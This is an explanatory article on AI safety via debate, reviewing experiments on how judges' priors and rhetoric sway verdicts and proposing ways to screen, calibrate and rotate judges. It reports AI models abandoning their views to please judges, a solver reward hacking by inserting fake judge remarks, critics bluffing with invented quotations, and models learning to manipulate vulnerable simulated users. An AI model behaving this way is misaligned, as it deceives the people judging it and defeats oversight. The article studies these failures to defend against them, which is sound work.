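In most debate experiments, the researchers assign the sides, but in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let AI models choose. They first put 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One dilemma was whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers repeated and reworded each question, and kept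 the 145 for which rewording didn't change any model's answer.

The researchers then told a model that it had to convince a judge, described the judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote each description so that the judge would probably disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution faced a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice.

When given a description of the judge, all four models frequently abandoned their own view for the one that suited the judge, but they rarely did so without a description. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, so facing an opponent does not reliably stop a model from abandoning its view.

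Although the models were arguably just following the prompt, which made winning the goal, training by debate sets the same goal through rewards. Suppose the arguments on some question favour the true answer by 3 to 1, and 30 of 100 judges start out more than 75% sure of the false one. A debater who can't tell the judges apart does best by always defending the true answer, which wins 70 verdicts. A debater who knows each judge's prior can win all 100 by defending the false answer to those 30 and the true answer to the rest. If both debaters know the priors and may pick the same answer, those 30 judges never hear the case for the true one.

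When the models debated each other, all four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. If that holds generally, a debater becomes less persuasive when it argues against its own view to please a judge, and honesty has an advantage as long as the debater's beliefs are true.

Another possible explanation is that models defending their own views were often defending the judge's view too, and won for that reason. The judge in these debates was Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective and given none of the personas. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and whichever side each took. Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part in this. Those beliefs were probably close to the debaters' own, since AI models tend to agree on questions such as whether to cheat in an online exam. Debates on questions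 where the debater and the judge disagree would separate the two explanations.

The real judge had no persona, so the experiment also can't show whether taking the judge's side helps a debater win, only that models act as if it does.

GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one matching the model's belief and one opposing it, without knowing which was which. It usually found the argument against the model's belief clearer and more relevant. A developer who asked judges to score the quality of arguments instead of picking an answer might therefore reward debaters for saying what they don't believe.

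### Rhetoric that moves human judges

A debater can also try to sway the judge through style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 369 people recruited online. Each person judged one AI-written debate about a detective story, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges never saw the story, and they earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

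The researchers wrote an ordinary debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as the tendency to trust longer or more expert-sounding text. They used four kinds of rewriting, each equally often for the true side and the false side, and left the opponent's speeches unchanged.

The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. That figure is half the gap between the last two rows of this table:

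| Side using the rhetoric | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 50% |

The 8.6 points come from a model in which the rhetoric helps both speakers equally. In the table, though, rhetoric added 21 points for the second speaker and none for the first, compared with the ordinary debates. The rhetoric may mainly have helped the side that was behind, but only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so the true pattern could be more even.

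None of the four kinds of rhetoric had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and only about 75 people judged each kind. The experiment therefore supports the idea that such rhetoric works in general, but it can't show which kind works best, or that every kind works.

The researchers also screened the rewritten debates with six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the rhetoric and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The result therefore overstates what a debater would gain from a first attempt. It may better reflect what a trained debater would gain, because training also keeps whatever has worked on a judge. The result also suggests that a debater could practise on AI judges and then use what it learned on people.

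Judges were poor at noticing the rhetoric. Of those who read a rewritten debate, 55% reported noticing biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who read an ordinary one. Only 30% could name the side responsible. Those who could had chosen that side less often than other judges (48% against 63%), which might mean that noticing the rhetoric protected them. But they answered after giving their verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have decided against it.

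Even judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, unlike confident judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments on little-known technologies. Keeping only confident verdicts may therefore fail when debaters try to impress the judge.

Even without the rhetoric, judges named the culprit 51% of the time by the paper's figures, no better than guessing. The researchers had made the task hard by accusing the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story suspected most. The rhetoric might matter less when the evidence is clearer, as jurors' leanings do.

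Liu and colleagues also report that judges were more accurate when the side with the truth spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Speaking order never changed within a story, so each figure comes from a different pair of stories. The stories differed greatly in difficulty, which weakens the evidence that speaking order affected accuracy.

The experiment concerns weaknesses that most people share, not any particular judge's prior. Judges had no prior beliefs about the fictional missing briefcase, and the rhetoric was the same for all of them. The researchers left out confirmation bias because it is hard to trigger through text alone. They also told the debaters to use the rhetoric, so the result does not show whether debaters would discover it themselves.

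### What debaters learn from a weaker judge

Training runs can show what debaters discover when only the verdict matters. In the run by Kenton and colleagues, the solver and the critic came from a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems, which resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

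In the comparison run, the solver had no critic and only had to convince the judge. This produced *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward is supposed to measure. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to use authoritative language and to add remarks written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

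With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. It peaked at 74.7% on problems held back from training, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

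Some of that stability may have come from slower training. The debate run used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses at each step. Running the comparison at the same pace would show how much this mattered.

The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a plainer account of the work. Limiting the critic to 150 words prevented this but left it less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

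Rewards also affected the debaters' behavior more than instructions did. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned in training to give right ones because those were easier to defend. So if exploiting a judge's leaning wins debates, a developer can't prevent it just by telling debaters not to do it.

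When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began bluffing and invented quotations from the solution. The judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought the judge's accuracy almost back to that of the stronger judge, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

Two smaller experiments bear more directly on leanings. In one, the researchers rewarded the critic when it led the judge to the correct verdict. The critic's model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its first assessment. If it was too resistant, the judge's first assessment overrode the critic's arguments during training and slowed the training of an honest debater.

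In the other, they trained on a fifth of the problems. Skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They attribute this to the judge making the same exploitable errors on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A general leaning is also an error that recurs across many questions. If this explanation is right, debaters should learn a judge's distrust of health agencies, for example, more easily than the facts about each vaccine.

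### A run in which hacking got worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less favourable result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the model Qwen3-30B learned to solve mathematics problems from a standard collection, with a weaker model as judge. Wells and colleagues also compared debate with a solver that had no critic and with one trained on true answers. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make unfounded criticisms that the judge believed, and this problem worsened during training.

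The two results are compatible if a solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Harsh and sometimes unfair criticism still gives the solver an incentive to answer correctly, as long as correct solutions are somewhat more likely to survive it. The developer then gets a better solver but can no longer trust the judge's verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting how long it could reason. With little mathematics left to learn, persuasion may have been the critic's easiest way to win. The runs also differed in their models, judges and training methods, so this explanation is untested.

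It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and favouring those that a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but optimising the critic as well made no clear difference. It would be good news if critics didn't need training, because an untrained critic would have had less chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. However, the main tests covered only 28 problems, and Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that stayed fixed did no better than no critic.

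### Judges with known priors

All these runs used mathematics, programming or puzzles, where researchers can check the answers. The judges were AIs, and nobody had manipulated their priors on the questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering one. No published run appears to have trained opposing debaters against judges with measured priors. Carro and colleagues measured their judges' priors in 2026, but they hid them from the debaters and did not train any models.

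The nearest thing is a study of one-sided persuasion. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained small models to change the mind of a larger one, Qwen2.5 7B, which had instructions to start out disagreeing. After each exchange, they asked the listener how far it agreed with the claim and with its opposite, and combined the answers into a score *S* between 0 and 1. When agreement rose, the persuader's reward was the share of the remaining disagreement that it had removed:

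reward = (*S* after − *S* before) / (1 − *S* before)

Moving the listener from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, earned 0.25. To help them model the listener, some persuaders also listed likely objections to the claim, and a separate predictor estimated how strongly the listener held each one.

On topics from the online forum Change My View, one persuader moved the listener by 12.8 points out of 100 before training, 17.4 after ordinary training and 23.0 with the predictions. The predictions raised persuasion in all six comparisons with the listener used in training, but in only seven of twelve with two other listeners. Some of the benefit was therefore probably specific to the training listener, which is one argument for rotating judges. But the persuader had no opponent and the claims had no established answers, so Han and colleagues could not test whether the predictions would help a debater more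 when arguing for a true answer or a false one.

Debaters may learn to recognise susceptible judges without such help. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. If debaters did the same to 2% of judges, a developer who read 20 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of the affected ones. A judge who can question the debaters, or whose probabilities they see, gives them more evidence of susceptibility than a judge who only reads the transcript.

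Other evidence suggests that tailoring arguments to the individual is less of a danger than training a model to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Persuasion training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive, while personalisation had a smaller effect. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. Those models had no opponent to correct them, but the result suggests that a debater trained to win could mislead judges without knowing their leanings.

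Telling the debaters about the judge did no visible harm in the one debate experiment that tried it. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge debates under different personas, and it was about as accurate whether or not the debaters knew the persona. Both debaters knew it, so the honest one could adapt its case too. But the personas hardly made GPT-4o judge like the people they were based on, so the dishonest debater had little to exploit, and neither debater had been trained to win.

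## How to screen, calibrate and rotate judges of AI debates

Developers can measure how much judges' priors affect verdicts and arrange the judging to limit the harm, though they can't remove the priors. A workable procedure has four steps. Some parts have been tried in AI debates, some come from courts, and nobody has tested the rest.

| Step | Tested in AI debate | Carried over from courts | Untested in AI debate |
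|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Recording answers and confidence before and after | – | Separating the pull of the prior from the pull of the truth |
| Screen | Recruiting equal numbers from opposing camps | Asking about specific attitudes, removing judges with a stake | Counting only verdicts on which opposed judges agree |
| Calibrate | Weighting or filtering verdicts by confidence | – | Weighting by track record, sending on doubtful cases, rewarding shifts in belief |
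| Rotate | – | Random assignment | Drawing equally from opposing camps, keeping a judge in reserve |

### Measuring what decides the verdict

The developer asks each judge for an answer and a probability before and after the debate. Most debates in training will concern questions whose answers nobody knows, so the developer mixes in some questions with known answers, without telling the judges which they are.

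Good test questions take careful preparation. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter their claims for qualities such as a reliable source, no giveaways in the style and an answer that wouldn't soon go out of date, then checked the claims by hand. Carro and colleagues matched each false statement to the true one in length and detail. They also point out that the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as divisive political ones, often have no agreed answer, which makes it hard to write test questions about them.

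A judge's record on ordinary questions may also be a weak predictor of how well they judge the questions that trained debaters steer towards. Irving notes that developers can at least identify those questions by watching the debaters. Developers should write test questions that resemble them, and replace the test questions as the debaters change.

With enough test debates, a logistic regression can separate two influences on the verdict:

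log odds of a verdict for A = *c* + *a* × prior + *b* × truth

Here "prior" is 1 if the judge leaned towards answer A before the debate and 0 if the judge leaned towards B. "Truth" is 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is. The coefficient *a* measures how strongly verdicts follow the judge's prior, and *b* measures how strongly they follow the truth among debates where the judge had the same prior. The developer should randomly choose which answer to label A.

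These numbers are invented. Two judges, Dana and Omar, each decide 200 test debates, and their mistakes fall evenly on A and B.

| | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Debates in which the judge started right | 180 | 100 |
| Of those, right afterwards | 162 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| Debates in which the judge started wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Of those, right afterwards | 4 (20%) | 80 (80%) |
| Right overall | 83% | 85% |
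| Prior coefficient *a* | 3.58 | 0.81 |
| Truth coefficient *b* | 0.81 | 3.58 |

Dana and Omar are about equally accurate overall, but Dana does well only because Dana's prior beliefs are usually right. The odds that Dana picks an answer are 36 times as high when Dana leaned towards it beforehand as when Dana leaned the other way, but only 2.25 times as high when the answer is correct as when it is wrong. For Omar, the factor is 2.25 for prior leaning and 36 for correctness. On a topic where Dana's prior beliefs were mostly false, most of Dana's verdicts would be wrong too.

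The estimate of Dana's truth coefficient is rough, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 2.0, because Dana started with the wrong answer in only 20 debates. If Dana had started wrong in half the debates, the interval would be about a third narrower, so the developer should choose questions that the judge is likely to get wrong about half the time.

A judge with well-founded beliefs who follows Bayes' rule will have a high prior coefficient, so a high coefficient doesn't prove bad reasoning. A low truth coefficient may mean only that the honest debaters argued badly. The developer should therefore compare judges who read the same transcripts.

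With stated probabilities, the developer can run a sharper test by regressing final log odds on initial log odds among judges of the same transcript. If these judges add independent evidence to their priors, as in Kovařík and Carey's model, a judge whose log odds start one unit higher should end one unit higher. A slope of about 1 therefore means that they count their priors once. The slope would be 2 if their priors also shifted their assessment of the arguments' strength by the same amount. A slope below 1 is harder to interpret because careless probability ratings also lower it.

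Rahman and colleagues published the closest analysis, but they studied a different question. They regressed accuracy on the judge's camp, allowing for differences between individuals. After debate, mainstream judges' odds of being right were 1.10 times those of sceptical judges (95% interval 0.71 to 1.71), and after consultancy 0.70 times (0.42 to 1.10). The camps may have been equally accurate after debate, but this could happen even if both simply voted for what they already believed.

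### Excluding judges or balancing them

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell suggest that debates could be unbiased even with a biased judge, if the judge is willing to adjust once a debater exposes the bias. A judge who welcomes any statement that reinforces the bias could make the debates more biased. They expect debate to help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it, though they describe this as only an intuition. On this view, the developer should worry about Dana and keep Omar, who starts out wrong half the time.

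Judges' beliefs about the topic are a separate matter. The developer can exclude people who hold a belief that seems false, or can balance them with people who hold the opposite one. The human experiments of Carro and colleagues give a rough idea of the stakes. After a debate, grounded judges were right 70% of the time and erroneous judges 44%. If two judges make their mistakes independently, the options compare like this:

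| Who judges | Debates that give a usable verdict | Usable verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded judges only | 100% | 70% |
| Erroneous judges only | 100% | 44% |
| One judge, drawn from an evenly split pool | 100% | 57% |
| One from each camp, counting only agreed verdicts | 48% | 65% |

Excluding one camp of judges gives the best result if the developer removes the mistaken camp and the worst if it removes the other. To beat the 65% from opposed pairs, the developer would have to identify the mistaken camp about 80% of the time. Balancing is safer because the developer needs to know only that people disagree, not who is right, but half the debates then produce no usable verdict. The 65% is also optimistic, since two people who read the same misleading transcript will sometimes make the same mistake.

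The paired judges should vote separately. In the experiments on pretrial publicity, discussion sometimes spread a bias to jurors who hadn't had it.

Balancing helps much less with AI judges that hardly move from their assigned beliefs. If two judges with opposed beliefs had Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rates (93.4% with a true belief and 8.1% with a false one), they would agree in only 14% of debates and be right in 56% of those. In the other 86%, the developer could withhold the reward. Irving and Askell make a similar suggestion for questions that depend on disagreements between people. They think an AI system can usually delay or do nothing safely in such cases.

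Excluding judges with strong priors can remove experts, because strong priors sometimes come from knowledge. A rule against anyone who is more than 90% sure about vaccines would remove immunologists along with conspiracy theorists. As long as people still know things that the AI doesn't, excluding confident judges discards some of that knowledge, which Recchia and colleagues think helped in an earlier oversight experiment. Balancing also loses some of it, because an expert's correct vote is cancelled out when the other judge disagrees.

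Whoever sets the test also has a lot of power over the verdicts. If the answer key is wrong, the test excludes the judges who could have exposed the mistake. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from sources such as NASA but did not have specialists check them. An occasional error does limited damage in an experiment, but in a permanent screening test it would affect every later debate on the topic. A developer could ask people from both camps to approve the questions and sources in advance, and could publish how many people from each camp the test removed. Death qualification in courts shows that a screening rule with a sensible purpose can still affect verdicts, since it makes juries more inclined to convict.

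The third objection is to relying on judges' claims of neutrality. Mock jurors' assurances that they could be fair did not reflect how biased they were, and there is no reason to expect debate judges' assurances to be more reliable. A judge who gives each answer a 50% probability may know nothing about the specific question but still hold a false general belief that will affect how they judge the debaters' arguments. Asking judges about their general beliefs and checking their past verdicts are both more informative than asking whether they can be fair.

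These points favour narrow grounds for excluding judges. A developer has good reason to remove a judge who has a stake in the outcome, or whose verdicts over many test debates are unrelated to which answer is correct. If a judge disagrees with the developer about the topic, that is a reason to keep the judge and add another who holds the opposing view.

### Weighting verdicts and sending them on

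Once judges have a track record, the developer can give the better ones more weight. For judges who err independently, the best weight is the log odds of being right, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A judge who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 80% judge outvotes three 60% judges.

This formula would give Dana a heavy weight because Dana is right 83% of the time, but that weight would be a mistake on any topic where Dana starts out wrong. The developer therefore has to keep a separate record for each topic or look separately at debates in which the judge started out wrong. Both need far more test debates than a single overall figure does. AISI lists as an open question whether giving less weight to poorly calibrated people improves training. Kohli found that, for AI panels on other tasks, weights of this kind recovered little of the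 accuracy lost to shared errors.

A developer can also correct a judge's stated confidence. If the judge's verdicts at 90% confidence have been right 70% of the time, the developer treats the next verdict at 90% as having 70% confidence. This doesn't change the verdict, but it reduces the judge's influence on a panel that weights votes by confidence, and it helps the developer decide which cases to review again.

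Low-confidence cases are the obvious ones to send to a second judge. In the data that Carro and colleagues used to test confidence filters, verdicts with a confidence below 85 were right only about 56% of the time, so a second opinion would risk little. But those were 72% of all verdicts, so this would mean a second judge for most cases. The second judge also has to differ from the first in some relevant way, such as holding the opposite general belief or having more expertise, or the second verdict will often repeat the first mistake.

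Sending on only the doubtful cases would miss many errors by confident judges. In the COVID-19 debates of Rahman and colleagues, 67 of the 134 wrong verdicts came from judges whose starting confidence was above 70. It might be better to also send on debates in which the judge was sure beforehand and kept the same answer, at least when the topic divides the pool of judges, though nobody has tested such a rule.

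### Paying debaters for changing the judge's mind

A debater who defends an unpopular truth may argue well and still lose. One remedy is to reward debaters for how far they move the judge and not for where the judge ends up. A shift reward would take the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues based on the judge's final probability, and subtract the logarithm of the starting probability:

reward = log₂(probability after / probability before)

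If the developer assigns the sides, scoring debaters on the shift in the judge's probability rather than its final level doesn't change how they should argue, because they can't alter the starting probability. The choice of score matters when debaters choose which answer to defend. If they are scored on the final level, they gain by picking the answer the judge already favours. Scoring the shift removes that advantage.

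It can also reward the wrong debater. The table compares the two rules in two invented debates. In one, the judge wrongly gives the truth a 20% chance, and the arguments favour the truth by 3 to 1. In the other, the judge is 90% sure of the truth and already knows the best evidence for it. The honest debater can only repeat that evidence, while the dishonest one adds a new, misleading point that favours the false answer by 2 to 1.

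| Judge's belief in the truth | Final level: honest debater | Final level: dishonest debater | Shift: honest debater | Shift: dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 43% (prior wrong) | −1.22 | −0.81 | +1.10 | −0.49 |
| 90% → 82% (prior right) | −0.29 | −2.46 | −0.14 | +0.86 |

Rewarding debaters for shifting the judge's belief favours honesty when the judge's prior was wrong and dishonesty when the prior was right. A debater free to choose a side would learn to attack well-founded beliefs, because the judge has already heard the good arguments for those beliefs, while the bad arguments against them may be new to the judge.

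Part of the problem is that a judge who is already 90% sure of the truth can gain only 10 percentage points of confidence, which earns the honest debater at most 0.15. Measuring the shift in odds would remove this limit, but the honest debater in the second example would still lose because the only new evidence was misleading.

The developer would face the same choice when correcting the verdict itself. Dividing out the first judge's prior leaves odds of 3 to 1 for the truth, but dividing out the second judge's leaves odds of 2 to 1 for the falsehood. Shift rewards therefore make sense only on topics where the judges' priors do no better than guesses on test questions. On other topics, the shift is more useful as a warning. When the judge moves towards one answer but still chooses the other, as in both examples, the developer could send the debate to a judge with the opposite prior.

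In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger proposes measuring the shift from a different starting point, a prediction of what a person will think at the end of the process. One model is trained to make this prediction, and a second writes arguments to move the person's view as far from it as possible. If the person's view stops moving, the prediction should already allow for every argument the second model can find.

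That would be reassuring with an open-minded judge. With a judge like Dana, the predictor can succeed by stating Dana's prior, because few arguments will shift it, so the answer can be stable but wrong. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the idea to groups of AI models, which act as traders and move a shared probability as they present evidence or reasoning. This probability reflects the models' collective beliefs, so if they all share a false belief, trading alone gives them no reason to correct it.

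### Correcting AI judges

AI judges allow checks that would be impractical with people. The simplest is to show the judge each debate twice, with the order of the two sides swapped. The developer can then count a verdict only if it is the same both times, or average the two results. Neither method corrects a judge's prior belief about the question.

The developer can also estimate in advance whether a panel will improve accuracy enough to justify the extra judges. Yang and colleagues used a single judge's accuracy and the correlation between the votes' errors to predict the accuracy of juries that sampled one model repeatedly. On one set of questions, the usual formula, which assumes independent judges, missed the real accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while the formula corrected for correlation missed it by 0.8. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors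 have a correlation of 0.44, the corrected formula predicts that the majority will be right 72% of the time, compared with 78% if the judges were independent.

Robust averaging works well when a few judges are broken or manipulated, but it can't correct a false belief that most of the panel holds. Acharya and colleagues tested their method with 13 AI judges and corrupted up to half of the scores. With 30% corrupted, a panel of three small models using the method outperformed the best single large model, which had almost 18 times as many parameters as the three combined.

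Counting a judge's wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately is also useful. In one set of 976 programming debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge approved a wrong solution 8.7% of the time and rejected a right one 3.4% of the time. A developer could respond by requiring more certainty before a solution is approved. That would probably reduce wrong approvals but increase wrong rejections, which is worthwhile if rewarding a bad solution does more harm than rejecting a good one.

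A companion article, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, recommends that before developers use debate to label rewards on a new kind of question, they check whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge verifies the criticism.

Poor record-keeping can make these checks unreliable. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of AI judges argue with each other, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and they hadn't saved the original outputs, so they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the discussion. In a study of priors, the same fault would look like a leaning towards A. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw outputs and every intermediate verdict. Since accuracy and bias also varied between models, a developer should repeat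 the measurements for each new version of the judge.

### What random assignment can and can't do

If one judge decides every debate, a debater can learn that judge's weaknesses, as Han and colleagues' persuaders seem to have done with the one listener they trained on. Assigning judges at random makes this less effective, because an argument that persuades only one judge in ten wins few debates.

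The judge's assignment has to stay hidden from the debaters to work well, because a debater who learns the judge's identity, or sees the judge's probabilities between rounds, can adapt to that judge. But hiding the probabilities also makes it harder for an honest debater to find out which point the judge hasn't accepted.

Random assignment doesn't correct a pool of judges that leans one way. Suppose 70% of judges favour one answer, 30% favour the other, and all of them vote for what they already believe. With one randomly assigned judge, a debater who defends the popular answer wins 70% of debates without knowing who the judge is. With random panels of nine that decide by majority vote, that debater wins 90%. Under random assignment, debaters therefore have an incentive to please the majority of the pool instead of a particular judge.

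Real judges do respond to arguments, so the effect on accuracy is smaller. At the rates Carro and colleagues found for human judges, a pool in which 70% of judges hold erroneous priors would reach the right verdict 52% of the time, and a pool in which 70% hold grounded priors would do so 62% of the time. Drawing equally from both camps would give 57% in either case. Balancing the pool therefore lowers accuracy by five points on topics where most people are right and raises it by five where most are wrong. This is worthwhile only if the developer doesn't know which topics are which, or if errors do more harm on the topics where most people are wrong.

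Random assignment also makes leanings easier to see. Each judge gets a similar mix of debates, so a large difference between judges' verdicts must come from the judges. Suppose a pool sides with health agencies in 55% of debates about them, and one judge does so in 80 out of 100. Chance would typically move that judge's figure by about five points, so a gap of 25 is strong evidence of a leaning. The developer can find it without knowing any of the right answers. This method won't reveal a leaning that the whole pool shares.

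Rotating AI judges means using several different models. The developer can also keep one model in reserve, using it to judge a sample of debates but never to supply rewards. If the regular judges increasingly favor a debater and the reserve judge doesn't, the debater has probably learned to exploit the regular judges. This check takes little compute, but it fails if the reserve model has the same weaknesses as the others.

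### Lessons from courts and debating tournaments

Most American federal trial courts assign new cases at random, mainly so that the parties can't choose their judge. This works less well when there are few judges to draw from. In some courthouses, a single judge hears nearly every case, and people challenging national policies have filed where they expected a sympathetic judge. In 2024, the body that sets policy for the federal courts recommended drawing judges for such cases from the whole district. Rotating AI debate judges within a small specialist team has the same weakness, because debaters can learn what the team as a whole believes.

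Federal judges must step aside, or *recuse* themselves, if someone could reasonably question their impartiality, for example because they own shares in a company in the case. General opinions about the law don't usually count. This matches the case for excluding debate judges who have a stake in the result, such as an employee whose bonus depends on the model's scores, while balancing the views of those who only have opinions. A federal judge usually makes the first decision on their own recusal, but someone else should decide for debate judges, because people are poor at detecting their own bias.

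Competitive debating has had to address judges' leanings more openly than courts have. At many American college tournaments, teams rank the judges beforehand and may strike some of them. The organisers then try to give each debate a judge whom both teams rank highly and about equally. At tournaments in the British parliamentary style, the organisers assign judges themselves, based on each judge's experience, test results and feedback, and keep judges away from teams with which they have close ties.

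Mutual ranking suits human debaters, who want a result that both sides will accept, but it is a poor way to choose judges for AI training. A debater rewarded for winning would rank judges by how easy they are to persuade, so a judge whom both sides rank highly might be neutral or just gullible. Strikes also remove people with minority views, as they do in jury selection. Central allocation is better, provided that the organisers don't have a stake in the answer.

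Debaters' rankings of judges could still be useful if the developer collected them without acting on them. If debaters who defend one kind of answer always want the same judge, they have probably detected that the judge favors that kind of answer. Nobody seems to have tried this, and debaters could learn to give false rankings if the developer ever used them to remove judges.

### What suits people, what suits AI judges and what it costs

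| Task | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating one judge's coefficients | 200 debates take about 37 hours | Cheap to run, but needs about 490 questions to find 100 that the judge gets wrong |
| Finding opposed judges | Expensive surveys, but real disagreement | Cheap to assign in a prompt, but may test obedience and not belief |
| Removing order effects | Vary the order between judges | Read each debate in both orders, at twice the cost |
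| Getting an unaided answer | Must come before the debate, and may commit the judge to it | Can come from a separate copy |
| Preventing tuning | Large pool, hidden assignment | Several models, one in reserve |

The 37 hours are based on 11 minutes per debate, the average for the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study. Those judges each judged only about nine debates, so estimating individual coefficients is realistic only for people who judge for weeks. With short-term judges, the developer can estimate coefficients for each camp and treat individual differences as variation around them.

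AI judges can judge thousands of test debates, but the regression needs questions that the judge initially answers wrong. Carro and colleagues' AI judges got only about one question in five wrong on their own, while people got about half of the same questions wrong. The developer therefore has to write many more questions for AI judges than for people.

Finding people with opposed beliefs is also expensive. Rahman and colleagues surveyed nearly ten people for each judge they used, for a single topic. A developer could spread the cost by surveying a large permanent pool about many topics at once, then drawing opposed pairs from it as debates come up.

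The easiest ways to cut the cost of AI judges are to shorten debates and use smaller panels. Rebuttals after the critic's opening message made little difference to verdicts in the programming and puzzle experiments, although they might still matter in training. Carro and colleagues consider the extra cost of using seven AI judges instead of three hard to justify.

Human judging takes a lot of time even without these safeguards. The 448 COVID-19 debates took about 82 hours of judges' time, and the judges gave 31 more right answers after the debates than before, or one more for every 2.6 hours. Using two judges for every debate would double the hours, so a developer with a limited budget should save opposed pairs of judges for topics on which the pool is divided and for groups whose test debates show a high prior coefficient.
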